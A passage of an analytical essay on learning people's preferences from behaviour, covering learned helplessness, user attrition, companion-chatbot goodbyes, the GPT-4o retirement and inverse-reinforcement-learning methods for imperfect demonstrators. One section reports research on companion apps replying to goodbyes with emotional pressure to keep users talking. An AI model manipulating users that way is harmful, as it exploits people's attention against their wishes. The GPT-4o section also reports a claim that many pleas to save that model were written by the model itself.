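People may also stay home because they think looking for company is useless. The classic research on this kind of resignation began with Martin Seligman and Steven Maier's 1967 experiments on dogs. Dogs given electric shocks they could not escape later failed to escape in a new setting where they could. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* explains that they stopped trying even when the way out was visible, but that shocks an animal could control had no such effect. Seligman and Maier called this learned helplessness. An algorithm that observed only the later stage, and assumed that the dogs understood their situation, would infer that they didn't mind the shocks.

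In similar experiments, people who were exposed to loud tones or given unsolvable puzzles then did worse at tasks they could control. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* sets out the original explanation, which is that people and animals learn that their actions make no difference. On that account, the unpleasant experience alone is probably not enough to cause helplessness.

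Seligman and Maier have since changed their minds. In *From helplessness to controllability*, Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) argue from brain research that prolonged stress produces passivity by itself, and that taking an action that works prevents it, because circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect the control and reduce the stress response. If they are right, telling a helpless person that their chances are good may help less than letting them succeed at something.

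The belief explanation is easier to express in the terms of inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose company is worth 10 to someone, seeking it costs 3, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, but the person believes the probability is 0.2. They compare

0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1

with 0 for staying home, and stay home. With the correct probability, the result would have been 0.6 × 10 − 3 = +3. An algorithm that assumes the person's beliefs are correct reasons that 0.6V − 3 must be negative, where V is the value of company, and concludes that company is worth less than 5 to them.

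Adding Boltzmann noise doesn't remove the error. With β = 1, the person goes out on about 27 per cent of evenings, and an algorithm that knows β and the cost infers

V = 10 × 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 3.3.

The inferred value is the true value multiplied by the believed chance and divided by the real chance. Someone who underestimates their chances by a factor of three therefore appears to want company only a third as much as they do.

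This algorithm can still predict the person's behaviour perfectly. If a nearby event cuts the cost of going to 1.5, both the algorithm and the person will estimate the net value of going at 0.5, when the true figure is 4.5. An assistant relying on the algorithm will therefore suggest a film worth 1 instead of the event.

The false belief can also last indefinitely, because a person who stays home learns nothing about their chances. Suppose the 0.2 estimate is based on the equivalent of one success in five attempts. A single good evening would raise it to two in six, or 0.33, just above the 0.3 threshold at which going out becomes worthwhile. If the estimate is based on ten successes in fifty, the person would need eight good evenings in a row to pass that threshold. An assistant that has stopped suggesting company makes the first good evening less likely, and will then treat each night at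 home as confirmation that it was right.

However, the analyst may be the one with the false belief, and the record of behaviour would be the same. Perhaps 0.6 is the average for the neighbourhood, but people often turn this person away because of a disability or an accent, and 0.2 is accurate for them. Staying home is then sensible, and an assistant that keeps urging them to go out leaves them worse off by an average of 1 per attempt.

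### Who is left in the data

People who withdraw also tend to drop out of studies. Sette and colleagues surveyed their students again after three months, and 159 of the 348 responded. Only three of the 23 avoidant students did, or 13 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of everyone else. Three people were too few to compare with the other groups, so the follow-up provides almost no information about the students who had seemed worst off. The researchers didn't ask why people had dropped out but suspect avoidance was part of the reason.

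An online service has the same problem whenever dissatisfied users leave. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models a service that different types of user join and leave at different rates, until arrivals balance departures for each type. At that point,

number of users of a type = arrivals per month / share who leave each month.

Suppose that 200 people join an app every month, of whom 100 gain 1 a month from using it and 100 lose 1 a month. If 10 per cent of the first group and half of the second leave each month, the app will settle at 1,000 satisfied users and 200 dissatisfied ones. The average newcomer gains nothing, but the average current user gains 0.67. Now suppose that the app becomes so unpleasant for the dissatisfied group that they all leave after a month. Only 100 of them will remain at any time, and the average gain among current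 users will rise to 0.82, although the app has not improved for anyone.

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) studies a recommender that has to learn each user's type from their responses, while dissatisfied users may leave for good. If a poor recommendation drives a user away, the system loses the chance to learn more about them as well as the immediate success. Simple learning methods can't handle two types of user, but the paper presents an efficient one that accounts for departures. A platform can therefore allow for people who quit, provided it correctly models why they leave.

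Dissatisfaction is only one reason people leave. Some people stop using a mental-health chatbot because they feel better. If most leave for that reason, the remaining users are those it has failed to help, and their records make the chatbot look worse than it is. To correct for attrition, an analyst has to know whether people left because they were dissatisfied or because they felt better.

### What happens after goodbye

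People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving, which gives the service a chance to stop them. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations in some of those datasets. They then tested how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's character and said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app.

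In five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The test can't show whether the companies planned this behaviour or it emerged in training.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

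| Reply to the goodbye | Further time in the chat | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

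In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, and others were objecting, including one who wrote, "Sorry that's a little creepy". An algorithm that treats messages as a sign of approval would still infer from this experiment that people prefer a chatbot seizing their arm to one wishing them a peaceful day.

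Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time either. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 but left enjoyment at around 57. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

The message counts are weaker evidence that people stayed against their wishes than they appear, because the researchers had told them to say goodbye and some may have been happy to continue. Wanting to hear the end of a story is also a real preference, and satisfying it takes only a minute and a half. The arm-grabbing is harder to defend, since it kept people talking but made others who read the exchange much more inclined to quit.

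The hint is the more attractive tactic for a company because it held people longest without raising their intention to leave. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. De Freitas's own participants did rate the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but that didn't make them want to quit. A company that relies on departures to detect problems would probably miss this manipulation.

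### The removal of GPT-4o

Sometimes the provider withdraws the service. GPT-4o, a model that many people found unusually warm, was the default in OpenAI's ChatGPT from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the app without notice. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, records the company's quick reversal. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

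On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that it had since made newer models warmer and more adjustable, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Developers kept access through OpenAI's API, though Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access.

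The 0.1 per cent figure shows that few users actively sought out GPT-4o, but it is poor evidence of how much people valued the model. OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, so if the figure covers everyone, most of the people counted could not have chosen it. Those who could had to select it instead of the default. Even so, 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would be about 700,000 people, and the figure doesn't measure how much the model mattered to them.

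Protest has the opposite weakness, because it shows strong feelings among people who chose to speak. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6 per cent did both. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over a longer period, to March 2026. About 22,900 of them gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, and a post could count towards two categories.

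| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11% |

GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sorted the posts into these categories, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Even so, they make it unlikely that the protest had a single motive. Some of it was about how OpenAI had acted. Lai found language about rights in 28 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 15 per cent of the others. Some overlap is unsurprising because the two ideas are closely related, but a person can resent losing a choice without needing the thing they would have chosen.

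Lai also suggests that users protested instead of switching to a competitor because many believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One user wrote of their companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." People who could easily switch had less reason to protest, so the posts probably overrepresent those who felt most attached.

### Value or dependence?

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief caused by attachment, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That seems too narrow, because many people complained about the quality of the replies or the lack of an alternative. Grief can also accompany a sound judgement of value, as it usually does when a friend dies.

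It helps to separate two quantities. Let v be how much better off someone is with the model than if they had never used it, and d how much worse off they are after losing it than if they had never used it. The loss they feel when it disappears is then

v + d.

The sum v + d is 9 for someone with v = 8 and d = 1, who has lost something good and will manage without it. It is also 9 for someone with v = 1 and d = 8, who gained little but came to depend on it, and for someone with v = −2 and d = 11, who would have been better off never starting. All three could write the same post. The $55 that students wanted for giving up TikTok alone was a similar kind of total.

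A company deciding how to retire a model needs to know only the sum, so it has good reason to give generous notice whatever causes the distress. To decide whether to offer a similar model to new users, it needs to know v, which protest does not reveal. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that the sum and v can diverge, since people with a warmer chatbot were sadder when the conversations ended but had no better wellbeing. OpenAI responded to users' attachment by making later models warmer, as they had asked, but according to Wu it also presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5.

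If distress came only from the adjustment, it would probably fade. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes supporters still campaigning in October 2026, eight months after GPT-4o's retirement. Some were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers others would need to run it. But users who had adapted by then would have stopped posting, so the campaign's survival is weak evidence about the typical user.

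The reaction also did not depend entirely on GPT-4o's character. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users were mourning that model too in November, and calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. GPT-6.2 may have been worse, or users may simply have grown used to GPT-5.6.

The appeals to save GPT-4o may not have been entirely the users' own words. In August 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote that many of the pleas he had received were "clearly written by 4o", in a message reproduced in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). That was his impression, and people often ask a chatbot to help them express something they sincerely feel. But if he was right, anyone using those messages to infer what users wanted was relying partly on GPT-4o's own output.

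## Can a reward be learned when no demonstrator is optimal?

The behaviour of the late-night scroller, the attached chatbot user and the lonely person who stays at home may be a poor guide to what they want. But a reward can sometimes be learned from several people even if none of them pursues it well, as long as they make different mistakes. Methods that attempt this need either extra information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations or a limit on how badly each person did, or an assumption about what kind of mistakes people make.

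### Ranking demonstrations and estimating skill

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. It looks for a reward function that gives the better of any two demonstrations the higher total, using the familiar exponential form:

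P(j is better than i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j))),

where R is a demonstration's total reward. Because the algorithm learns what separates good attempts from bad ones, it can aim for behaviour better than any it has seen. Given 12 recordings of a partly trained program playing each of eight Atari games, T-REX beat the best recording in seven. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best recording, but in Hero it scored nothing.

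The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. In a task with a simulated hopping robot, T-REX still worked when about 15 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order. It also worked when a program's attempts were ranked by the order it produced them during training, on the assumption that later attempts were better. *TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX to a fixed dataset in which only some demonstrations are ranked.

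D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, needs no human ranking. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy's actions, and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. This fails for the bedtime scroller. The copy scrolls on 90 nights in a hundred and pure noise reduces that to 50, so D-REX ranks the versions that sleep more as worse and learns that sleep is bad. The method assumes that demonstrators do better than chance, but the scroller, who meant to sleep every night and managed ten, does much worse.

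Another approach is to estimate how skilled each person is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model a person's choices as a mixture of the best policy π\* and a random choice among n actions:

π(a | s) = ρ π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/n.

The skill level ρ can vary with the situation, so one person may be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. The algorithm estimates everyone's skill and the best policy together, from demonstrations labelled only by who provided them. It outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included robot control and chess endgames. But the model treats all mistakes as random, so if everyone scrolls on 90 nights out of 100, it can fit the data by treating people as 80 per cent skilled at scrolling.

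*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) allows for systematic mistakes by giving each person their own β and their own bias in how they perceive the reward. This helps when people's biases differ. But if the phone attracts everyone by 3 units more than they would endorse, the analyst can fit the data just as well by adding those 3 units to the true reward and setting every bias to zero. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that no reward fits the data better than the true one, but they don't prove that it is the only reward that fits this well.

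### Turning a shortfall into a constraint

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards without modelling how mistakes arise. For each demonstrator, someone declares a suboptimality bound ε, a limit on how far the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The analyst then keeps every reward function consistent with all the bounds.

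To make this precise, let d be the share of a person's time that goes to each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, so the return r · d lies between 0 and 1. A reward r is consistent with a person's record if

(best achievable r · d′) − r · d ≤ ε,

where d′ ranges over everything a person could do. The left-hand side is the person's shortfall under r. The best achievable return is the largest of a finite number of linear expressions, so each bound amounts to a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can handle even when there are many people.

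Suppose there are three activities, scrolling, reading and sleeping, and consider only reward functions that put all the value on one of them. Demonstrator A splits their time equally between scrolling and reading, demonstrator B between reading and sleeping, and each has a bound of 0.5.

| Where all the value lies | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 0.5 | 1 | A only |
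| Reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both |
| Sleeping | 1 | 0.5 | B only |

From A's record alone, the rewarded activity could be scrolling or reading. From B's alone, it could be reading or sleeping. Only reading fits both records, even though neither person reads more than half the time.

If value can be spread across activities, more than one reward satisfies both bounds. For example, a reward of two-thirds for scrolling, one-third for sleeping and nothing for reading satisfies them, since A falls short by a third and B by exactly a half. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy that is known or assumed to be worse, such as acting at random. They select the reward for which the demonstrators' average return exceeds the baseline's by the most. A and B spend half their combined time reading, compared with a third for someone acting at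 random, so this rule again puts all the value on reading.

A bound that is set too low can exclude the true reward. If all the value really lies in sleeping, A's shortfall is 1, which exceeds the declared bound of 0.5, so the analyst discards the true reward and concludes that people want to read. The analyst can't detect this error from the output, because a reward that values everything equally makes everyone optimal and so satisfies any set of bounds. Looser bounds make the error less likely, but they also rule out fewer rewards, and a bound of 1 rules out none. Kim and colleagues' guarantees assume that no bound excludes a true reward.

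The method also assumes that everyone pursues the same reward. This is reasonable when several operators steer one robot, but A may like scrolling and B may like sleeping, in which case the method is wrong to infer that either of them loves reading.

### When another person helps

Adding a person never enlarges the set of possible rewards. It shrinks the set exactly when, under some reward still in the set, the new person would fall short by more than their bound. In the example, adding B shrinks the set because the all-scrolling reward is consistent with A's record but would give B a shortfall of 1, which exceeds B's bound.

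Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary for the set to shrink. Suppose the new person spends a share α of their time on things nobody else has done, and the others' records cover n combinations of situation and action. The set then shrinks whenever the new person's bound is below α/n. For B, α/n is 0.5/2, or 0.25. B's bound of 0.5 fails the test, but B's record still shrinks the set.

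A smaller set is useful only if what remains is close to the truth. Kim and colleagues measure the error by taking the truly best behaviour and finding its largest shortfall under any remaining reward. Their first guarantee is that

error ≤ distance from the best behaviour + average bound,

for any weighted mixture of the demonstrators, where the distance adds up the differences in how time is spent. If sleep has all the value and somebody sleeps on 90 nights in a hundred, with a bound of 0.1, the error is at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. For A and B the same formula gives 1.5, which is no help because the error cannot exceed 1.

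The second guarantee doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to the best behaviour. Under some rewards, the truly best behaviour would fall short of the optimum by more than a tolerance δ. The analyst can exclude such a reward if, under it, some demonstrator would do worse than the truly best behaviour by more than ε − δ. The demonstrator's total shortfall would then exceed their bound, ε. The theorem also requires that demonstrator's shortfall to be within δ of the bound under some reward that makes the truly best behaviour optimal. If enough demonstrators meet these conditions to exclude every reward under which the truly best behaviour falls short by more than δ, the error is at most δ.

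This condition is demanding because people must fail in sufficiently different ways, and the bounds must be nearly exact as well as true. A and B don't meet it. Under the all-scrolling reward, B and a person who reads all the time both earn nothing, so B does no worse than the reader.

### Where pooling and ranking go wrong

Kim and colleagues prove that even when their first guarantee makes the error arbitrarily small, the maximum-entropy and ranking methods can fail on the same data. In the bedtime example, suppose that sleep is best, one person sleeps on 99 nights in a hundred with a suboptimality bound of 0.01, and nine others scroll every night with a bound of 1. The scrollers' bounds exclude nothing, but the sleeper's bound implies that scrolling can be better than sleep by at most about 0.01. A maximum-entropy method with β = 1 for everyone pools the records and, because people scroll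 on about 90 per cent of nights, puts all the value on scrolling. Giving the scrollers a lower β would only raise the number of them needed to produce this error.

In the ranking example, one person sleeps every night, two read on 95 per cent of nights and sleep on the rest, and one scrolls every night. T-REX receives three correct comparisons, which rank the sleeper and each reader above the scroller. It then puts all the value on reading, because reading helps to explain two of the three comparisons. This failure depends on which comparisons are missing. If T-REX also received comparisons ranking the sleeper above each reader, it would put all the value on sleep.

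### Portals and arithmetic

In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a map of 20 by 20 squares to reach one corner. Twenty portals could shorten the journey, but demonstrators ignored any they didn't know about. The team scored each learned reward by how far the truly best behaviour fell short when judged by that reward. They averaged the scores over 20 random maps, and lower scores are better.

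| What the demonstrators knew | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knew one more portal than the last | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knew a single, different portal | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are more impressive because nobody in them was close to optimal, yet the learned reward was nearly right. The maximum-entropy method hardly improved as more people contributed. But it fixed β at 1 for everybody, so the experiment doesn't show how well Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, which estimates each person's β, would have done.

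The second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators could use one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. After training, the team checked how often the model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With Kim and colleagues' method, the rate rose from 64 per cent with one demonstrator to 75 per cent with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

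These demonstrators did share a mistake, since for any given tool four out of five wrote "unknown". Kim and colleagues' method could overcome this because its baseline was an answer with "unknown" at every step. By choosing that baseline, the researchers had identified the mistake for the algorithm.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The choice of baseline can determine which reward is selected for the bedtime scroller. Suppose that sleep has all the value, so the person's true shortfall is 0.9, and that someone correctly declares a bound of 0.9. This bound allows the all-sleep reward, but it also allows the all-scrolling reward, under which the shortfall is only 0.1. If the baseline is acting at random, the selection rule puts all the value on scrolling, because the person scrolls more than chance would predict. If the baseline is scrolling every night, the rule puts all the value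 on sleep, because the person sometimes sleeps. An analyst would have to know that constant scrolling is bad before choosing the second baseline.

A thousand more people with the same habit and the same bound would only repeat the same constraint. One person who scrolls on only 20 nights in a hundred, with a bound of 0.2, would be enough to exclude the all-scrolling reward, provided they want the same thing as the others. Such people may be hard to find if a feed pulls all its users in the same direction, and those who resist it may like it less.

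A newer method, from *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), deals with shared mistakes more directly. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good policy with the same bad one, in different proportions. The algorithm is trained to predict which demonstrator produced each step, and uses the differences between demonstrators to separate the two policies. It doesn't reliably identify which policy is good, so an expert has to check a few of its labels. The main experiments used five checks, but one worked about as well.

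In tests with simulated robots, where the good policy supplied between 10 and 90 per cent of each demonstrator's steps, the algorithm labelled more than 99.9 per cent of steps correctly. When the good policy supplied only 5 to 15 per cent, between 43 and 79 per cent of the steps the algorithm labelled as good were good. Further training, with the robot practising in the simulator, raised this to at least 88 per cent. The method needs people to differ in how often they lapse, so it couldn't separate the policies if everyone scrolled on exactly 90 per cent of nights.

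The single check is small but important because it resolves the same ambiguity as Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, in which a person who wants the opposite and errs in the opposite direction behaves identically. Anyone can see whether a robot is walking or falling over, but when the behaviour is a person using their phone at one in the morning, the expert who checks the label is deciding whether that person is making a mistake.

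### People who are still learning

Comparing a person with their earlier self makes it more likely that all the demonstrators want the same thing. Someone new to an app may use it badly at first and better later, and the change could show what they wanted.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Karim Abdel Sadek and three colleagues at Berkeley, sets out what an observer can infer in this situation from two different assumptions about the learner. A no-regret learner may use any method of learning, as long as the average loss from not always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. With a\* as the best action and a_t as the action at time t,

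Σ (R(a\*) − R(a_t)) ≤ f(T),

where the sum runs over T steps and f(T)/T goes to zero. A Boltzmann learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the truth over time.

| | Which action is best | The probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational person's choices | The value of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret learner | Recoverable | Impossible | Impossible |
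| Boltzmann learner | Conjectured | Conjectured | Recoverable |

"Recoverable" means that the observer's average error goes to zero. To find a no-regret learner's best action, the observer can predict that the learner's last action is best. The observer's total loss is then at most f(T) + 1, hardly more than the learner's own.

The impossibility proof uses a learner who takes the same action from the first day. Somebody who falls asleep at eleven every night has no regret whether they value only sleep or value scrolling just as much. Their behaviour is the same under both, so any guess stays wrong by a fixed amount for at least one of the rewards, however long the observer watches. The theorem rules out a method that works for every no-regret learner, so a learner who explores more may still reveal more.

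A Boltzmann learner never stops trying the worse options, so the observer can recover all the values. The observer counts how often the person has taken each action and converts the proportions into rewards, as with the ninety nights. Early mistakes gradually lose their influence. Suppose sleep is worth 2.2 more than scrolling and β = 1, but the person thinks the two are equal for the first 100 nights before discovering the truth. The estimated difference is about 0 at night 100, 1.8 at night 1,000 and 2.15 at night 10,000.

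The guarantee applies only after the person has tried every action, and it weakens if they take some actions very rarely. The entries marked "conjectured" concern a particular speed of learning. An observer who knows every value to within e can pick an action that is at most 2e worse than the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner doesn't capture the limits of human rationality, because it eventually estimates the rewards perfectly.

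### What a change of behaviour can reveal

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a demonstrator's learning can help the observer infer their preferences, although in the results above it looks like only a delay. In their simplest example, a person chooses twice between two actions, A and B. A produces an apple and B a banana, but sometimes the outcomes switch. If they switch half the time, the choice makes no difference, and a person who knows this chooses at random and reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A person who is still learning may choose A, get an apple and choose A again, which shows that they like apples.

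Giles and Chan then built a small decision problem with four possible reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, so no amount of data from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who had finished learning could distinguish them. But after observing 500 attempts by a learner with β = 5, the algorithm gave the correct reward function a probability close to 1.

On a small map of slippery ice, learners revealed more about the reward than practised demonstrators when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less when choices were precise (β = 10). In randomly generated problems, each attempt by a learner usually revealed less, but the attempts together revealed more because they covered more of the options.

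Giles and Chan's result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because they assume much more. Their algorithm is given the person's learning method, their starting estimates and the outcome of each choice, so it can work out how the person would have reacted under each possible reward. When it wrongly treated a learner on the ice as someone who had finished learning, the probability it assigned to the true reward barely rose from the initial 4 per cent, even after 181 attempts. It usually worked well enough when given the general type of learning without the exact settings. All of these learners were simulated.

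### When practice makes the habit worse

Both approaches assume that practice brings people closer to what they want. Suppose somebody scrolls on 30 per cent of nights in their first month with an app, 60 per cent in the second and 90 per cent from then on. They may be discovering how much they like it, or forming a habit they would rather not have. T-REX with a ranking by date would infer that scrolling is the goal, because the later months contain more of it. An observer who assumes the person is a no-regret learner would predict scrolling on most nights, and averaging would eventually estimate the reward for scrolling at 2.2 units above that for sleep. If the person wanted to sleep, their regret would be growing, and none of these methods would detect it.

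Giles and Chan's idea may help here, because learning and habit should react differently to experience. Someone who is learning and minds being tired should scroll less after an unusually bad morning, while someone scrolling out of habit may carry on as before. Some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, whereas a learner who liked it less should want it less. To use such evidence, an analyst would need a record of how each night turned out and a model of habit to compare with the model of learning. Giles and Chan didn't simulate habits, but their results with the wrong model suggest that treating a habit as learning could mislead an algorithm badly.

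Withdrawal breaks the assumptions in another way, because someone who underestimates their chances of finding company can stay home indefinitely. One assumption requires the learner to eventually stop missing out on the better option, and the other requires them to arrive at the true values. An algorithm built on either will treat staying home as the person's settled preference. The best evidence that they want company is probably the evenings when they still went out, but averaging gives those evenings less weight with every night they stay in.

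## Who may say that a person's behaviour is a mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no one can tell from behaviour alone whether the ninety late nights were lapses. An assistant that treats them as lapses therefore relies on someone's judgement, and its designer has to decide whose judgement to use.

### At eleven o'clock and at breakfast

The person holding the phone has the simplest claim to judge whether their behaviour is a mistake. They know how tired they are, whether the music next door has stopped and what they have to do tomorrow, and they will bear most of the consequences. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. If that person is the authority, the ninety nights show what they want, and the assistant should leave the phone alone.

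The same person may judge their behaviour differently at bedtime and at breakfast. The economist Robert Sugden doesn't think this disqualifies them from judging it. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's book as an attempt to replace utilitarianism, the dominant moral basis of economics, with contractarianism, which looks for arrangements that each person could accept as being to their own advantage. Sugden wants people to have opportunity, meaning the freedom to get whatever they turn out to want, even if that changes during the day. An assistant built on this principle would keep both the phone and a quiet bedroom available, and would not favour either. But the principle is hard to reconcile with the choices of Allcott and colleagues' participants, who gave up money to keep a feature that only removed options.

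Allcott and colleagues side with the person planning ahead. They favour policies that would help people act on their long-run preferences while preserving as much agency and flexibility as possible. The planner decides without a phone in hand and can weigh the evening's scrolling against the next morning. If the planner is the authority, the assistant should help the person stop scrolling and get to bed.

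People can also misjudge an experience when they judge it in advance. At breakfast, someone may think about what a sensible adult does at eleven o'clock and forget how good an hour to themselves feels. The economist Douglas Bernheim has warned that people choosing in advance may over-intellectualise, and may fully appreciate an experience only in the moment.

The planner's verdict can also depend on how far ahead they plan. Take someone who divides a reward t days away by 1 + t, and for whom scrolling is worth 1 on the night and costs 1.4 the next day. Deciding one day ahead, they value scrolling at

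1/2 − 1.4/3 = +0.03,

so they plan to scroll. Deciding two days ahead, they value it at

1/3 − 1.4/4 = −0.02,

so they plan to sleep. On Monday this person would choose the phone for Tuesday night and sleep for Wednesday night, although the two nights are identical. An analyst who defers to the planner still has to say which day's plan counts.

### Leaving some choices out

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is good for people without deciding which of their selves is the real one. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions of the choice, such as the time of day or the layout of a menu. An option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. Under weak assumptions this relation has no cycles, so an analyst can use it to find options that no other option beats.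 Any criterion that ranked more pairs would sometimes have to overrule a choice.

Suppose the scroller chooses scrolling at eleven at night, but at breakfast chooses sleep by setting the phone to lock that evening. Suppose also that they never choose to lie awake when they could scroll or sleep. Scrolling and sleep then both rank above lying awake, but neither ranks above the other. Even without the breakfast choices, the ten early nights would have prevented us from ranking scrolling against sleep, unless the conditions on those nights were different in some way.

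Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends this caution by arguing that the criterion needs no unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. Inverse reinforcement learning needs such assumptions, but they let it give an answer where Bernheim and Rangel's criterion often gives none.

Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst remove some choices from the record before applying the criterion. The analyst must justify this with evidence other than the choices themselves, chiefly evidence that the person failed to take in information about the options. In one of their examples, a person picks x after hearing the options described, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should trust the first choice and discard the second. Bernheim later added that a choice of this kind counts as a mistake only if the person would choose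 differently once they understood the options.

The rule covers a scroller who has lost track of the time or believes that the phone helps them fall asleep. It helps less with one who knows that it is midnight and how tomorrow will feel, but carries on. Bernheim and Rangel also mention impairments that stop people from doing what they have decided to do. An analyst could count compulsive scrolling as one, but someone would have to decide when a strong temptation becomes an impairment. If an analyst removes the eleven o'clock choices merely because they look unwise, the conclusion that sleep is better will result only from that removal.

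### Is there a rational person inside?

Another possible authority is the person as they would be with full information and time to reflect. The economist John Harsanyi called what they would then want their "true" preferences. This standard seems to respect people's values and correct only what they would want corrected. It works well for false beliefs. If an assistant tells the scroller that the phone is keeping them awake and they put it down, the assistant has not overruled them.

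Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that the standard works more generally. In the approach they call preference purification, economists treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

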